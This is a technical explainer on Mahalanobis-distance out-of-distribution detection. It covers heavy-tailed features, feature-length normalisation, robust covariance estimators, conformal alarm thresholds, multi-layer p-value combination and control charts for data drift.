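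One correction is then to multiply the shared matrix by each class's ratio and add the determinant term when comparing classes. For ImageNet, this needs 1,000 extra numbers instead of 295 million. With Gaussian features, 100 held-out images from a class would determine its ratio to within about half a percent. The coupled diagonal model contains a similar scale factor, but it also drops the correlations within each class and fits separate variances, so its results don't isolate the effect of the scale factor.

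## What if the features are not Gaussian?

A scale factor for each class can correct for differences in spread between classes, but inputs of the same class can also differ in scale. For example, a sharp photograph might produce larger values in every feature than a faded one of the same object. More training data cannot remove this variation, because it comes from the features themselves rather than from errors in the estimated covariance.

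### Why more data does not help

Suppose an input's deviation from its class mean is $z - \mu = r g$, where $g$ is Gaussian and $r$ is a positive factor that varies independently from input to input, with $E[r^2] = 1$. The covariance of $z$ is then the covariance of $g$, and the score is $D^2 = r^2 Q$ with $Q \sim \chi^2_d$. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D^2) = d^2 \operatorname{Var}(r^2) + 2d\,E[r^4].$$

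If $r$ varies by 20%, $r^2$ varies by about 40%. With 768 features, this variation alone gives the score a standard deviation of about $0.4 \times 768 \approx 307$, compared with 39 under the chi-squared law. Familiar inputs no longer lie in a thin shell, and adding features doesn't help, because the relative spread of the score stays near 40% for any $d$.

Under the Gaussian model, a shift of eight standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.87 with 768 features. If familiar and OOD inputs both vary in scale by 20%, the same shift gives only about 0.56. To catch half of the OOD inputs while accepting 95% of familiar ones, the detector then needs a shift about three times as large as under the Gaussian model. These figures assume the exact covariance matrix, so more data would not improve them.

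Fitting a heavier-tailed distribution, such as a multivariate Student's t, would describe the scores better but would not improve detection. If all classes share the same shape, the density still depends only on the distance to the class mean and falls as that distance grows, so the ranking of inputs stays the same.

The variation is also hard to see in single features. In this example, the average fourth power of a standardised feature is about 3.5, near the Gaussian value of 3, even though the score's spread is eight times too large.

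Real features may behave better than this. Janiak and colleagues, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the score as the squared length of the deviation times a factor that depends on the deviation's direction. They found that the two usually partly offset each other, because longer deviations tend to lie along directions that the score weights less.

### Heavy tails in ImageNet networks

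In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein investigated why the distance works well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features and 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. On NINCO, an OOD set that its makers checked by hand for ImageNet objects, the distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, compared with 31.3% for a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy.

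They first looked at the length of the whole feature vector, measured from the origin. For a Gaussian class, the squared length has mean $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2$ and variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\|z\|^2) = \sum_{i=1}^d \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the coordinate of the class mean along eigen-direction $i$. If many directions share the variance, lengths should hardly vary within a class. Artificial feature vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians did behave this way. The real SwinV2 features did not: their lengths had heavy tails, and they varied much more than predicted both within classes and between them.

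Müller and Hein also used quantile plots, which compare the sorted values of a feature with those expected from a normal distribution. If the two match, the plot is a straight line; heavy tails bend its ends. Along three directions, the features of SwinV2 and of DeiT3, another transformer, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. But these plots pool all classes after subtracting the class means, so they would show heavy tails even if every class were Gaussian, as long as some had more variance than others. The variation in length within each class is better evidence against the Gaussian model.

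To compare class covariances with the shared one, they computed

$$M_c = E_u\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2) + (\operatorname{tr}A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}, \qquad A_c = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c - \hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

and averaged it over classes. Here $u$ is a random direction in whitened coordinates, so $M_c$ is the average squared relative error from using the shared variance for class $c$. For SwinV2 the average is 0.26. The square root is about 0.5, which means that a class's variance along a random direction typically differs from the shared one by half.

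Sampling error is too small to explain this. For Gaussian classes of 1,280 images with identical covariances, it would contribute only $2/1280 \approx 0.002$, because the direction $u$ does not depend on the sample. The measure is therefore less sensitive to sampling error than the distance between estimated matrices that Linderman and colleagues used.

### How short feature vectors escape detection

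Müller and Hein found that the SwinV2 score of a test image rises with the length of its feature vector, whether the image is familiar or OOD. OOD images with short feature vectors are therefore mistaken for familiar ones.

Shrinking an OOD input's feature vector toward zero can bring its score below the detection threshold. Suppose a class has mean $(10, 0)$ and uncorrelated features with variances 25 and 1. The large variance lies along the class mean, as it would if inputs differed mainly in length. An OOD input at $(8, 6)$ scores 36. At half the length, $(4, 3)$, it scores 10.4. The zero vector scores 4, which is below the 95% threshold of 6 for two features. Shrinking the vector removes its unusual second coordinate, and the remaining distance from the class mean adds little to the score because the variance in that direction is large.

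The same thing happened when Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2 features of OOD images by a constant. The detector caught every OOD image when the features were twice their original length, and accepted all of them at half the length or less, down to the zero vector. This is strong evidence that length itself affects detection, because the fitted Gaussians stayed the same.

Length alone is not a reliable OOD score, though. NINCO photographs often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, while artificial noise images tend to have shorter ones. Müller and Hein suggest that images with little variation in colour, such as plain black ones, activate the network only weakly. This would explain why a detector can miss images that look nothing like its training data.

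### Scaling every feature vector to length one

Their remedy is to replace each feature vector by

$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

before estimating the class means and the shared covariance, and to do the same to every test input. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. In the two-feature example, $(8,6)$ and $(4,3)$ both become $(0.8, 0.6)$ and get the same score. The method needs no retraining and has no setting to tune.

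Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, this reduced the mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. On one of the networks, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the mean reduction is 6.6 points instead of 7.6. For the relative distance, the mean FPR95 over all the networks fell from 41.8% to 38.9%.

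The table gives the variance mismatch and the FPR95 for six of the networks, before and after scaling. "Augreg" is a training recipe with carefully chosen image alterations and regularisation. "Augreg2" starts from an augreg network but fine-tunes it with different settings.

| Network | Mismatch, before | Mismatch, after | FPR95, before | FPR95, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
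| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Scaling reduces both the mismatch and FPR95 in each of the first five networks. Across networks, the two are much less closely related. ConvNeXtV2-B has a large mismatch but detects OOD images about as well as the augreg network, so good detection doesn't require a good fit to a shared Gaussian. The augreg2 network has a moderate mismatch but the worst FPR95 of the six.

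Scaling also spreads false alarms more evenly across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar test images, the plain SwinV2 detector rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the scaled one rejected images from 728. With 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% of images at random would affect about 920 classes, so the false alarms are still substantially uneven.

Müller and Hein report three networks on which scaling made the average FPR95 worse. Two are augreg transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size model and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. Their features already have similar lengths and nearly normal tails, so scaling has little to correct and may also discard useful information. The augreg2 network has the same architecture and slightly higher accuracy, but its feature lengths vary strongly, so fine-tuning settings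 alone can determine whether the Gaussian model fits.

The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, with an increase from 49.5% to 52.0%. Scaling helped it on near-OOD data (75.5% to 65.4%) but hurt it on far-OOD data (32.2% to 43.0%). A ResNet-101 showed the same split, but with a small net improvement. For these networks, length seems to carry information about far-OOD images that scaling removes.

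Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial noise, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the noise images. The plain distance failed 5 tests with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP transformer. After scaling, it passed every test with all three models.

### Choosing how much length to keep

Janiak and colleagues make the amount of scaling adjustable. They replace each feature vector by

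$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta},$$

which keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features alone, and $\beta = 1$ gives every vector length one. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 10 and 20 end up with lengths of about 3.2 and 4.5, so their ratio drops from 2 to 1.4. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in length, and a value above 1 reverses them.

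The best value varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and it was sometimes negative. A deployed detector has no OOD data for finding it, so Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from familiar data:

1. For each $\beta$ on a grid from $-2$ to 2, transform a held-out part of the training features.
2. Estimate their local dimension $m$. In $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius grows like the $m$-th power of the radius. For an input whose $j$-th nearest neighbour lies at distance $r_j$, the estimate is $\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log(r_k/r_j)\right]^{-1}$ with $k = 50$. Average it over inputs.
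3. Sort the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance and fit a straight line to their logarithms. Its slope is $s$, so a large $|s|$ means that the variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next.
4. Compute $P(\beta) = m|s|$ and choose its most pronounced peak or trough away from the ends of the grid.

The rule uses $P$ because networks with a lower $P$ tended to detect OOD inputs better when their features were unmodified. For a single network, however, the curve of $P$ against $\beta$ often has a peak, and the rule then chooses the $\beta$ where $P$ is *highest*. Janiak and colleagues note that the pattern across networks need not determine the best $\beta$ within one. The main justification for the rule is therefore how well it performs.

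On twelve transformers with ImageNet as the familiar data, the plain distance had a mean FPR95 of 37.2% with $\beta = 0$, 36.0% with $\beta = 1$ and 35.3% with the chosen values. For the relative distance, the means were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. Most of the plain distance's gain over $\beta = 1$ came from two vision transformers on which scaling features to length one ($\beta = 1$) raised FPR95 by about three points. On those two, the chosen $\beta$ gave almost exactly the same results as no scaling. On the other ten networks, the average gain over $\beta = 1$ was only about 0.2 points. In this comparison, the rule helps mainly by avoiding scaling when it would hurt.

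### Estimators that resist outliers

Another way to handle heavy tails, from classical statistics, is to limit how much extreme training points influence the covariance. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator uses only the $h$ training points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which are roughly the most compact subset.

With one feature, the covariance determinant is the variance. The training values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45 have mean 10 and variance 247, so a new value of 20 scores only 0.4. The score is this low because the outlier, 45, raises both the mean and the variance. The five values with the smallest variance are 1 to 5, with mean 3 and variance 2. With that mean and variance, 20 scores about 145.

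Realistic samples have too many subsets to try them all, so the usual algorithm starts from several small subsets, fits a mean and covariance to each, keeps the $h$ points with the smallest distances, and repeats until the subset stops changing. Setting $h = (n+d+1)/2$ tolerates the most contamination, while $h = 0.75n$ uses the data more efficiently when outliers are rare (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*). The method assumes that at least $h$ points are clean and form one roughly ellipsoidal cluster. It also needs $h > d$, since otherwise every subset's covariance matrix has determinant zero.

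They also use a cellwise version, which discards individual feature values instead of whole inputs and adds a penalty for each value it discards. Before fitting either version, they project the features onto fewer random dimensions to keep the computation stable. If an OOD shift points in a random whitened direction, though, keeping $q$ of $d$ dimensions multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{q/d}$, so keeping a quarter of them halves it.

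Tyler's estimator keeps every training point but removes its length. For deviations $x_i$ from a known centre, it solves

$$\hat\Sigma_T = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{x_i x_i^\top}{x_i^\top \hat\Sigma_T^{-1} x_i}.$$

The matrix appears on both sides of the formula, so it is computed iteratively, starting from the identity and rescaling the result after each step. Doubling $x_i$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by four, so a distant point has no more influence than a near one in the same direction. The estimator assumes ellipsoidal contours but nothing about how lengths vary, and it requires more samples than features. It recovers the covariance only up to a scale factor, and that factor doesn't affect ranking.

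Neither the MCD nor Tyler's estimator solves the problem of varying scale. In the model $z - \mu = rg$, both estimates and the ordinary covariance approach multiples of the same matrix as clean data accumulate, so in the limit they rank inputs identically. Each new input's score still contains its own $r^2$. Müller and Hein's method differs because it rescales the test input too. Resistant estimators can help when outliers contaminate the training data, or when heavy tails make a small sample unreliable.

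*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses MCD because an agent's recorded observations may be contaminated with extreme ones. MCD produced the large gain on the Breakout frames.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) looked for inputs in which an attacker had replaced words to change a classifier's predicted label. The class covariance matrices of its BERT and RoBERTa features had smallest eigenvalues of around $10^{-12}$, so the method reduced the features with kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, before applying MCD. The combined method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and network. This result doesn't separate the effects of kernel PCA and MCD, and the task was to detect manipulated versions of familiar text, not text from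 another source.

MCD can make matters worse when training data are clean but scarce. In the simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, it widened the gap between training and test points. With 2,000 features and 5,000 points, the most resistant choice of $h$ keeps only 3,500 points. Estimating the covariance from a random 3,500 would already lower the separation from 77% to 65% of what the true covariance gives. MCD selects the most compact points instead, so its estimate fits the sample's random quirks even more closely.

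### Detectors without a Gaussian model

A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't assume the features are Gaussian, so clusters can have any shape. It scales each feature vector to length one, stores the vectors of all training inputs, and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them. It needs much more storage, however. For ImageNet with 768 features, the detector must keep about 980 million numbers, compared with about one million for class means and a shared covariance.

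The table gives mean FPR95 from Müller and Hein's two sets of networks and from the twelve transformers of Janiak and colleagues.

| Detector | 44 ImageNet networks | 12 ImageNet transformers | 8 CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 42.5% | 37.2% | 52.5% |
| Distance, length-one features | 34.9% | 36.0% | 44.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 38.2% | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.1% | 50.9% |

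On ImageNet, nearest neighbours do worse on average than the Mahalanobis distance on unscaled features, even though a Gaussian fits those features poorly. When the features are scaled to length one, the Mahalanobis distance beats nearest neighbours on all 44 networks. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours beat the unscaled version on six of eight networks, but they beat the scaled version on only one, by less than 0.1 points.

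These results don't show that the Gaussian model is right. The nearest-neighbour detector drops the covariance matrix as well as the Gaussian assumption, so it can't put extra weight on directions in which familiar inputs hardly vary. Whitening the scaled features before searching for neighbours would separate the effect of cluster shape from the effect of weighting. A mixture of several Gaussians would be more flexible than the current model, but Müller and Hein remark that nobody has yet made such mixtures work well on ImageNet without changing how the network is trained.

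The Mahalanobis distance did less well in a wider comparison on small datasets. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ranked 22 scores on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They used a fine-tuned vision transformer and VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained from scratch with three different methods. Scaling features to length one improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons with VGG-13 and 61% with the transformer, but the scaled distance was rarely among the scores statistically tied for best.

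With VGG-13, the best-performing scores for near-OOD data used the classifier's raw outputs, and most of those for far-OOD data compared features with class means or decision boundaries. With the transformer, reconstruction errors and residuals did well. Training also mattered, since the plain Mahalanobis distance did reach the top group on some far-OOD data when VGG-13 was trained with a loss that lets it abstain from predicting.

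On ImageNet, the result agrees with Müller and Hein's. The scaled distance was the best score most often, in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried removing low-variance directions from the VGG-13 features. This improved the plain distance in 50 of 64 comparisons but did not bring it into the top group.

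## How should the alarm threshold be set?

Using a detector requires choosing the score above which it raises an alarm. AUROC doesn't help with this choice, because it depends only on how the scores rank inputs. The usual aim is a fixed false-alarm rate, such as flagging 5% of familiar inputs.

### Three candidate cut-offs

The table compares three ways to aim for 5%, for 2,000 Gaussian features and a covariance matrix estimated from 5,000 samples.

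| Cut-off | Assumptions | Value | Familiar inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared quantile | Gaussian features, known mean and covariance | 2,105 | nearly all |
| F quantile | Gaussian features, ordinary covariance estimate with $n > d$ | about 3,560 | 5% |
| Quantile of held-out scores | Held-out inputs are exchangeable with future ones | about 3,560, varies with the sample | 5% on average |

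The F quantile comes from the distribution of a new input's score when the covariance is estimated, so it corrects for the estimation error that makes the chi-squared threshold unreliable. But it still assumes that the features are Gaussian. In the earlier example with 768 features whose scale varies by 20% between inputs, about 38% of familiar inputs exceed the chi-squared threshold of 834 even if the covariance is exact. The F quantile is no better in that case, because it equals the chi-squared quantile when data is unlimited.

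The F distribution also applies only to the plain distance. Shrinking the covariance, scaling features to unit length, or subtracting a background distance changes the score's distribution, usually to one with no simple formula. Setting the threshold at a quantile of held-out scores works for all these variants.

The held-out inputs must be familiar ones that influenced neither the covariance nor the network. Leaving an input out of the covariance estimate isn't enough if the network trained on it, since the features of training inputs tend to lie closer to their class means than those of new inputs. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, note that scores of training and test images are not exchangeable, because the network's weights depend on the training images. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*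 (2026) explains that if new familiar inputs tend to score higher than the reference inputs, they look more unusual than they are, and false alarms become too frequent.

The same applies to settings such as the shrinkage strength, because held-out inputs used to tune them are no longer independent of the detector. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) therefore runs its final calibration only after freezing the model.

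### A p-value from ranks

Let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be the held-out scores and $S$ the score of a new input. The rank-based p-value, known as a conformal p-value, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S_j \geq S\}}{m+1}.$$

Suppose that the new input is familiar and exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the $m+1$ inputs is equally likely. This is true of independent draws from one source. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to be the largest, the second largest and so on down to the smallest. So $p$ takes each of the values $1/(m+1), 2/(m+1), \dots, 1$ with equal probability, and

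$$P(p \leq \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(m+1) \rfloor}{m+1} \leq \alpha.$$

Flagging inputs with $p \leq \alpha$ gives a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the features. Ties can only increase $p$, which makes false alarms rarer. The rate is also at least $\alpha - 1/(m+1)$, by the bounds in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025).

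With $m = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags an input when its score exceeds the 50th largest held-out score. Much smaller held-out sets also work, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that $m$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 19 inputs for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 999 for $\alpha = 0.001$. With fewer, even the largest possible score can't trigger an alarm.

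The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. Once a particular set has fixed the cut-off, the true false-alarm rate is the share of all familiar inputs above it, and this may be more or less than 5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give its distribution, which for 999 held-out inputs is Beta(50, 950). The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1001}} \approx 0.0069,$$

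or about 0.7 percentage points. Nine sets in ten give a rate between about 3.9% and 6.2%. With 99 held-out inputs the standard deviation is 2.2 points, and with 9,999 it is 0.2.

Controlling the average false-alarm rate may not be enough for someone who will use only one held-out set. With 999 held-out inputs, flagging an input only when at most 40 held-out scores are at least as large keeps the true false-alarm rate below 5% for at least 90% of held-out sets. The average rate falls to 4.1%, and the detector misses a few more OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of guarantee for every threshold at once, but the adjustment is larger. With 1,000 held-out inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) also finds that such corrections reduce detection.

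### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave each input a random score would satisfy it and catch only 5% of OOD inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that no calibration method can guarantee more without information about the OOD inputs.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over classes, so it can be 5% overall but higher in some classes, as with the tight and wide classes earlier. One could instead calibrate each class on its own held-out inputs, but this needs far more data. With 50 held-out images for an ImageNet class, the rule flags an image when at most one of them scores at least as high. The average false-alarm rate is then 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across classes.

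Class-specific p-values raise another difficulty because the detector doesn't know the input's true class. Haroush and colleagues consider using the largest p-value over all classes, which keeps the guarantee because it is never smaller than the p-value for the true class. They also consider using the predicted class's p-value, which loses the guarantee because the prediction may be wrong. With this second method, they bound the false-alarm rate by the classifier's error rate plus $\alpha$ times its accuracy. For a classifier with 78% accuracy and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 26%, though the actual rate may be much lower.

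Exchangeability can fail too. If a hospital replaces its scanner, new images of healthy patients may no longer resemble the held-out ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the guarantee as "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free", and lists the options as collecting new calibration data, modelling the shift or giving up the guarantee. Deliberately altered inputs also fall outside all of these guarantees.

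### Why most alarms can be false

The rarer OOD inputs are, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 70% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, then 100,000 inputs produce 70 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.4% of the alarms are correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% has limited benefit because it also lowers the detection rate. If scores for in-distribution and OOD inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector catches only about 18% of OOD inputs, and about 15% of its alarms are correct.

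When inputs arrive in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the batch's $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $iq/N$, and flags the first $i$ inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for rank-based p-values, even though they all rely on the same held-out set.

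With too few held-out scores, however, the procedure may flag nothing. With 999 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For the 100,000 inputs above and $q = 0.1$, at least 1,000 inputs would need that value before the procedure flagged any. Only about 100 familiar inputs and at most 100 OOD ones would have it, so the procedure would normally raise no alarms.

### Combining p-values from several layers

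Different layers can reveal different kinds of OOD input, which gives each input several p-values $p_1, \dots, p_L$. Fisher's rule combines them into

$$T = -2\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_l.$$

If $p_l$ is uniform, the chance that $-2\log p_l$ exceeds $s$ is $e^{-s/2}$, so $-2\log p_l$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of these terms over $L$ *independent* layers then follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom.

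Layers of a network are not independent, because each computes its output from earlier ones. In the extreme case, ten layers all give the same p-value $p$, and Fisher's rule counts the same evidence ten times, giving $T = -20\log p$. The 95% threshold for 20 degrees of freedom is 31.4, which $T$ exceeds whenever $p$ is below 0.21, so the false-alarm rate is 21% instead of 5%. The error is proportionally larger at stricter levels, where a nominal rate of 0.1% becomes about 10%.

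Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers of a ResNet, and even between distant layers of a DenseNet. They still use Fisher's sum $T$, but they don't assume it follows a chi-squared distribution. Instead, they treat it like any other score and compare it with its values on held-out images, which restores the guarantee however strongly the layers are correlated.

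They also applied this to the Mahalanobis distance, on the 18 pairs of network and OOD set from the 2018 experiments. With a shared covariance at each layer, the combined score caught an average of 86.7% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The method of Lee and colleagues, tuned without OOD data, caught 83.9%, even though it also perturbs the input. But the combined score did much worse on some pairs. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as OOD data, detection fell from 66.5% to 22.9%.

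With a separate covariance for each class, the average was only 74.2%, and the score detected no out-of-distribution inputs in the three tests of the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 images for up to 512 channels, which is close to the ratio at which the covariance can no longer be inverted. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the average to 87.5%, although that fraction was chosen for its results.

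Other rules control false alarms under any dependence between layers, without calibrating the combined score. One multiplies the smallest p-value by $L$. Another, due to Vovk and Wang, doubles the average p-value. *p-DkNN* (2022) uses their work on averaging p-values to combine layers in a nearest-neighbour detector. Both rules are conservative. For example, if all layers give the same p-value, doubling the average is unnecessary and makes the false-alarm rate half the intended rate.

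Magesh and colleagues instead adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the scores of a single input, and flag the input if any score is unusual enough. They argue against simply adding the scores. To see why, suppose two independent scores are standard normal for familiar inputs, and the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate. If OOD inputs raise the first score by 3 and lower the second by 3, the distribution of the sum doesn't change, so the sum catches only 5% of them. Testing the scores separately, with the same overall false-alarm rate, catches about 85%. But if both scores rise by 1.5, the sum catches 68% and the separate tests about 56%.

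### A regularised Hotelling test

Chan, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations*, look for a score whose distribution is known even with many features. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Running one image through the network $n_2$ times with different random weights gives $n_2$ feature vectors. The test compares their average $\bar z_2$ with the average $\bar z_1$ of $n_1$ training vectors:

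$$T_\lambda = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar z_1 - \bar z_2)^\top (\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\bar z_1 - \bar z_2).$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the pooled covariance of both groups. Adding $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible, much as shrinkage does. Chan and colleagues choose $\lambda$ for each image from three candidates, then use random-matrix theory to standardise $T_\lambda$ so that it is approximately standard normal. They set the alarm threshold with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

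With CIFAR-10 as familiar data, SVHN as OOD data and a small convolutional network, the standardised test had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.823 without standardisation and 0.825 for the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. With ordinary fixed weights, entropy did slightly better than the test (0.802 against 0.791). The comparison omits the plain Mahalanobis distance. On retinal photographs, where training data were scarce, the full method reached 0.934 and the best competitor 0.911, but the competitor's results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

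The normal distribution is a doubtful basis for a threshold because it assumes that the $n_2$ vectors are independent draws from the population under test. They all come from one image and differ only in the random weights. More passes bring their average closer to that image's own features, not to the training average, so with enough passes the test would reject almost every familiar image. Calibrating the threshold on held-out images would avoid this problem, which AUROC can't reveal.

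### Control charts for gradual change

Sometimes no single input is alarming, but the mix of inputs slowly changes. Factories have long used control charts to notice such drift in their products. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, apply two kinds to medical images. The three-sigma chart raises an alarm when a value lies more than three standard deviations $\sigma$ from its usual mean $\mu_0$. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations over time. For upward shifts it computes

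$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k),$$

where $x_t$ is the value on day $t$, and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum tracks downward shifts. Common settings are $k = \sigma/2$ and $h = 4\sigma$. If the daily value rises permanently by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about $\sigma/2$ a day and crosses the limit after about eight days. A three-sigma chart would take about 44 days on average.

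Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and charted the daily average score. In the first test, the familiar images were horizontal CT slices and the OOD images were vertical ones. Halfway through, the share of OOD images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The three-sigma chart didn't raise one until day 37, and then returned to normal. In a similar test with chest X-rays, CUSUM raised an alarm after one day. When the OOD images were children's chest X-rays, CUSUM detected the change quickly but also gave several false alarms before it.

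The CT test used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of feature vectors, so it doesn't show how well the Mahalanobis distance tracks drift. The comparison may also be unfair to the three-sigma chart. Zamzmi and colleagues describe limits based on the spread across individual images, but an average over 100 independent images has a tenth of that spread. If they used the same limits for daily averages, the chart was unlikely to detect a small shift.

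They also applied the three-sigma rule to single images, using the mean and standard deviation of the training scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule should flag 0.3% of familiar images. With the Mahalanobis distance, it flagged about 15% of familiar CT slices and 97% of OOD ones. The excess could arise if training images score lower than new familiar images, or if the score distribution has heavy tails. Setting the limits from held-out images would correct for both.

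Using Fisher's rule to combine the rank-based p-values of a day's images, instead of using a chart, can raise too many false alarms. The p-values all depend on the same held-out set, so if its scores happen to be low, every new image looks unusual at once. Bates and colleagues show that when a batch contains three times as many inputs as the held-out set, Fisher's test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.
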